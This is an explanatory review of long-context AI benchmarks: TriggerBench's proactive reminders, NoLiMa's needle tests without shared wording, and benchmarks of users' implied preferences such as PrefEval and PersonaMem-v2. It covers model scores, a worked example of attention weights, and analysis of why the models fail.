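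GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, missed fewer than 2% of the plain reminders when it reasoned at length before answering. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it gave 92.6% of them, compared with 51.2% for GPT-4.1. The lack of shared words is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a strong reasoning model in conversations of this length.

Its weakness is unnecessary reminders, which it gave in 56% of the cases where the user had already dealt with the problem or was not breaking the rule. This makes the benchmark's overall score hard to interpret, because reminders are the right answer in 976 of the 1,265 tests. A program that always gave the scenario's reminder would score 77.2%. GPT-5.2 scored higher, at 83.2%, but Qwen3-235B with thinking and GPT-4.1 scored lower, at 74.9% and 60.0%.

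Zhang, Wang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that false alarms would be heavily penalized. On a sample of the tests, its score rose from 41.7% to 55.0% where no reminder was needed, but fell from 92% to 57% where the user had added another request. The instruction mostly made the model less likely to give reminders, and did little to improve its judgment of when one was needed.

The general instructions also gave the models some help. For every category except safe coding, they included a direction to watch for objects the user might forget, approaching appointments, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks, which is close to a list of the four categories. An assistant without such instructions would probably give fewer reminders.

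### Are the categories with more shared words easier?

The next table shows the overlap in each category and the percentage of needed reminders that two models gave. GPT-4.1's safe coding scores are calculated from its totals and its scores in the other four categories. The last column gives results for Qwen3-235B when it had to solve a competition math problem between the two messages and its long solution stayed in the conversation.

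| Category | Jaccard overlap | Pairs with no shared word | GPT-4.1, short | GPT-4.1, 40,000 tokens | Qwen3-235B, after math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical adherence | 0.139 | 5% | 96.2% | 90.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe coding | 0.021 | 58% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 66.3% |
| State tracking | 0.005 | 94% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 40.0% |
| Attention recovery | 0.002 | 96% | 96.4% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Temporal grounding | 0.001 | 98% | 58.7% | 25.9% | 26.3% |

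Logical adherence has by far the most word overlap, and it was the easiest category in the long conversations and after the math problem. GPT-4o still scored near 90% on logical adherence at 100,000 tokens, while its scores in the low-overlap categories fell sharply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the shared words help the models retrieve the rule.

That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit attention recovery, which has almost no overlap. In short conversations, GPT-4.1 did as well on attention recovery as on logical adherence. The overlap figure may be misleading here because it seems to cover only the message about the review itself. In the example about the cousin, the user breaks off by mentioning "a long math problem" and promising to return to the work afterwards. The later message mentions "the math problem" again, which could lead a model back to the interruption,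 and from there to the unfinished review.

The categories differ in more than their wording. The researchers measured similarity of meaning with sentence embeddings, and pairs in logical adherence scored higher (0.63, compared with 0.46 to 0.49 in the three low-overlap categories). Noticing that 85 is more than 50 may also be easier than working out that lunch will run past 14:15.

Comparing scenarios within one category would be fairer. Safe coding is the obvious choice, since about 28 of its pairs share no content word and 20 share at least one. But with so few scenarios, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

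Search programs give clearer evidence because they have to find the earlier message by similarity. One system in the study used embeddings to pick the six earlier messages most similar to the latest one, and passed only those to GPT-4.1. The search found the rule in 95.5% of the logical adherence scenarios, but the relevant message in only 72.2% of the state tracking scenarios and 56.6% of the temporal grounding scenarios.

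In one conversation about photography, the user mentions an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 PM. Later, after an afternoon of sorting camera files, the user asks what time it is. The program retrieved six messages, all about photography, so GPT-4.1 gave the time (4:35) and didn't mention the toast. When the later message also contained an unrelated request, the program found the relevant earlier message in only 15.4% of the temporal grounding scenarios. A different system, which wrote important facts into a permanent note during the conversation, still had the fact available in 90.2% of them.

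### Asking for the reminder in advance

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also made the earlier messages more explicit. They added a request that the model speak up if the user seemed to have forgotten ("please give me a heads-up"), without hinting at what the later message would be. GPT-4.1 then gave many more of the reminders:

| Category | Short, implied | Short, explicit | 40,000 tokens, implied | 40,000 tokens, explicit |
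|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 57.4% | 100.0% | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| Temporal grounding | 58.7% | 81.1% | 25.9% | 58.0% |
| Logical adherence | 96.2% | 99.2% | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| Attention recovery | 96.4% | 98.2% | 73.2% | 89.3% |

The request doesn't supply the missing knowledge and, by design, contains no words from the later message. It removed every failure in the short state tracking conversations, so GPT-4.1 had been able to find the fact all along but had not treated it as something to act on. This comparison comes closest to isolating a failure to apply a fact, but a request also makes the message stand out, which could help the model find it among 40,000 tokens.

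To test memory alone, the researchers ended the same conversations with a direct question. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly, even at 100,000 tokens. Without a question, it gave over 90% of the reminders when it saw only the two relevant messages, but under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The share for Qwen3-235B with thinking fell from 96% to 44%.

The researchers take this to mean that the models retain the fact but fail to connect it with the later message. However, the direct question specifies what to look for and usually repeats words from the earlier message. In one scenario, the user plugs a laptop charger into a conference room wall, and the direct question is "Where did you put the laptop charger?" An invented alternative, "Where can I find the thing that powers my computer?", has the same answer but different wording. If GPT-4o did much worse on such reworded questions,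 the shared words would explain some of the gap.

### NoLiMa: direct questions in other words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) already uses such questions, but about long texts instead of conversations. It adapts the "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask the model about it. In most versions the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find it by matching them. *NOLIMA* removes that cue. One needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

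The researchers first measured each model's base score, its accuracy on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 99.3%, so a lack of necessary facts evidently could not explain any large drop on longer texts. They defined a model's effective length as the longest text on which it keeps at least 85% of its base score. GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens, although the model accepts 128,000.

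Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* page on GitHub lists scores up to July 2025. The table below shows results as of then, and stronger models have since replaced every model in it.

| Model | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 94.4% | 68.2% | 48.4% | – |
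| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4% | 64.7% | 41.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% | – |

To test whether long texts were harder for reasons unrelated to wording, Modarressi and colleagues asked questions that repeated the needle's words, much like asking who lives next to the Semper Opera House. Accuracy stayed close to perfect even at 32,000 tokens, so length reduced accuracy mainly when there were no words to match. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained a word from the question, such as "Dresden", made the original task even harder. The shared word misled the models, much as shared words do in a wrong reply with high overlap.

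GPT-4o correctly answered at least 98% of TriggerBench's direct questions with 100,000 tokens of context, but only 62.4% of NoLiMa's questions with 64,000. The two benchmarks use texts that are too different for a strict comparison.

### Why longer texts need shared words

Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention. As in DIM, the 2019 dialogue model, the weights on all the words add up to 1, so in a longer text the same total is divided among more words.

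In an invented example, a repeated word scores 12, a related word scores 5 and every irrelevant word scores 0. The weight on the relevant word is e^s / (e^s + n), where s is its score and n is the number of irrelevant words.

| Irrelevant words | Weight on a related word | Weight on a repeated word |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 99% |
| 32,000 | 0.5% | 84% |

In the longer text, the repeated word keeps most of the weight and the related word gets almost none. Real models compute attention in many separate units called heads, and training can make some heads sensitive to meaning. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses NoLiMa to look for such heads in six models, and tests the selection by disabling those heads and checking the models' answers.

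Reasoning before answering could help by supplying the missing word overlap. A model that thinks about Dresden may write down its landmarks, and once it has written "Semper Opera House" it can find the needle by matching words. Adobe Research reports that on the ten hardest pairs of questions and needles, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 55.5% to 73.0% at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9% to 10.1% at 32,000. On the same pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from a base score of 100% to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%. Both did better than GPT-4.1 (45.4%), which answered without reasoning first.

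In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) tried to help models by labeling parts of the text with categories. With thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94.7% at 250 tokens and 45.6% at 32,000. Adding the labels and their definitions raised the 32,000-token score to 52.4%. The gain is modest, given that the researchers knew what the needles were about and based the categories on the benchmark's own list of needle keywords.

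### NoLiMa in 2026

The task is still very hard for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens, compared with 86.4% on an ordinary question-answering task of the same length. At 32,000 tokens the scores were 17.2% and 77.0%. Changing how the model represents word positions raised its NoLiMa scores to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000. A model this small may also lack some of the facts the questions depend on, and its results don't show what the leading models can do.

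*UNREAL* (2026) examines how the content of distracting text affects scores, comparing random passages with passages that a search retrieved for the question. The text always included the passage with the answer. Retrieved passages lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as the researchers added more. Dialogue researchers had similarly found that a test is easy when its wrong replies are chosen at random.

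*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative newer version of this test, using models including GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The model receives a text of up to a million characters with numbered lines and must cite the lines that support its answer. In one example, line 1,284 states that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish.

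The citation helps separate the causes of failure. A model that cites line 1,284 but names someone else has found the fact but failed to use it, perhaps because it lacks information about brandade. If a model answers "Stuart" but cites an unrelated line, it may have guessed, and the usual scoring would still count the answer as correct.

To account for missing knowledge, Banerjee and colleagues add a second sentence to some texts that states the linking fact. If a model succeeds only with that sentence, it probably lacked the linking fact. In another version, the added sentence contradicts real-world facts, so a model has to follow the text over its own knowledge. In this version, the share of answers that were correct and backed by the right lines fell well below the share that were correct. When an answer needed two lines, models also tended to cite only one.

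Finding the right line doesn't guarantee a right answer either. As Banerjee and colleagues note, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) had shown that accuracy falls as texts get longer even when retrieval is perfect. A drop in accuracy between short and long texts on NoLiMa is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't lack the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the model failed to find the needle.

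### Preferences that users only imply

Benchmarks for personal assistants are closer to the original purpose of personas. They put a user's tastes into a long conversation and test whether the model later takes those tastes into account.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) presents a benchmark called PrefEval. In one of its settings, the assistant offers four options and the user picks one and explains why. After 300 more turns, or about 100,000 tokens, the user makes a request that this preference applies to. The researchers tested each model with and without a general reminder to take the user's preferences into account. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for each of ten topics in travel, entertainment and lifestyle.

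| Model | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.6% | 70.1% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 5.1% | 65.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.3% | 39.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.1% | 35.7% |

The reminder doesn't repeat the preference, so a model that succeeds when reminded must be able to find the preference by itself. Claude 3 Sonnet succeeded about 70% of the time with the reminder but hardly ever without it. Without it, the model mostly failed because it didn't apply a preference it could find, as with GPT-4.1 in the short TriggerBench conversations. Both models are old, and GPT-5.2's results on TriggerBench suggest that newer ones need much less prompting.

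Users in PrefEval express their preferences fairly openly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) points out that a user who turns down an option by saying "The documentaries don't really interest me" has stated a preference quite plainly. The paper's own benchmark, RealPref, includes preferences that users express through metaphors or rhetorical questions, and others that emerge from experiences spread over several sessions. "Implicit" therefore means different things in different benchmarks, so their scores aren't comparable.

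*HorizonBench* (2026) tests the effect of wording by rewriting the same conversations so that users either state their preferences explicitly or only imply them, while the rest of the test stays the same. The comparison uses 981 questions, many about preferences that change over time. Across 25 models, average accuracy was 27.9% with explicit wording, 27.0% with the neutral original and 26.4% with implied wording.

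The order is as expected, but the difference is only 1.5 points. Wording had little chance to matter because the models got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong even when users were explicit. The main difficulty was keeping track of change. Models often chose an answer that matched the user's old preference, and both rewrites made this mistake more common, raising its rate from 38.2% with neutral wording to 49.7% with explicit wording and 58.8% with implied wording. According to *HorizonBench*, explicit wording makes the outdated preference as noticeable as the new one, while implied wording makes the new one harder to infer.

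*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) better tests whether models fail because they can't find the evidence. The researchers cut the text from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing conversations unrelated to the user, which should make the relevant ones easier to find, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Models with strong reasoning, such as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, did best, so the harder part seems to be inferring the preference from what the user said.

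*PersonaMem-v2* also reveals a shortcut based on stereotypes. The models were right 48.9% of the time when a user's preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Some of the correct answers must have come from guessing what people of a certain kind usually like. Removing word overlap from a benchmark does not prevent this guessing, but testing the models without the user's history would expose it.

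*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) includes that test. It measures how well 54 language models infer unstated preferences at five levels of memory, starting with none. One level supplies the user's full history and the next adds an explicit profile, so the difference in scores shows how much a model gains from seeing the preferences stated. The top level gives the model the summary from which the researchers generated the data, to estimate the best achievable score.
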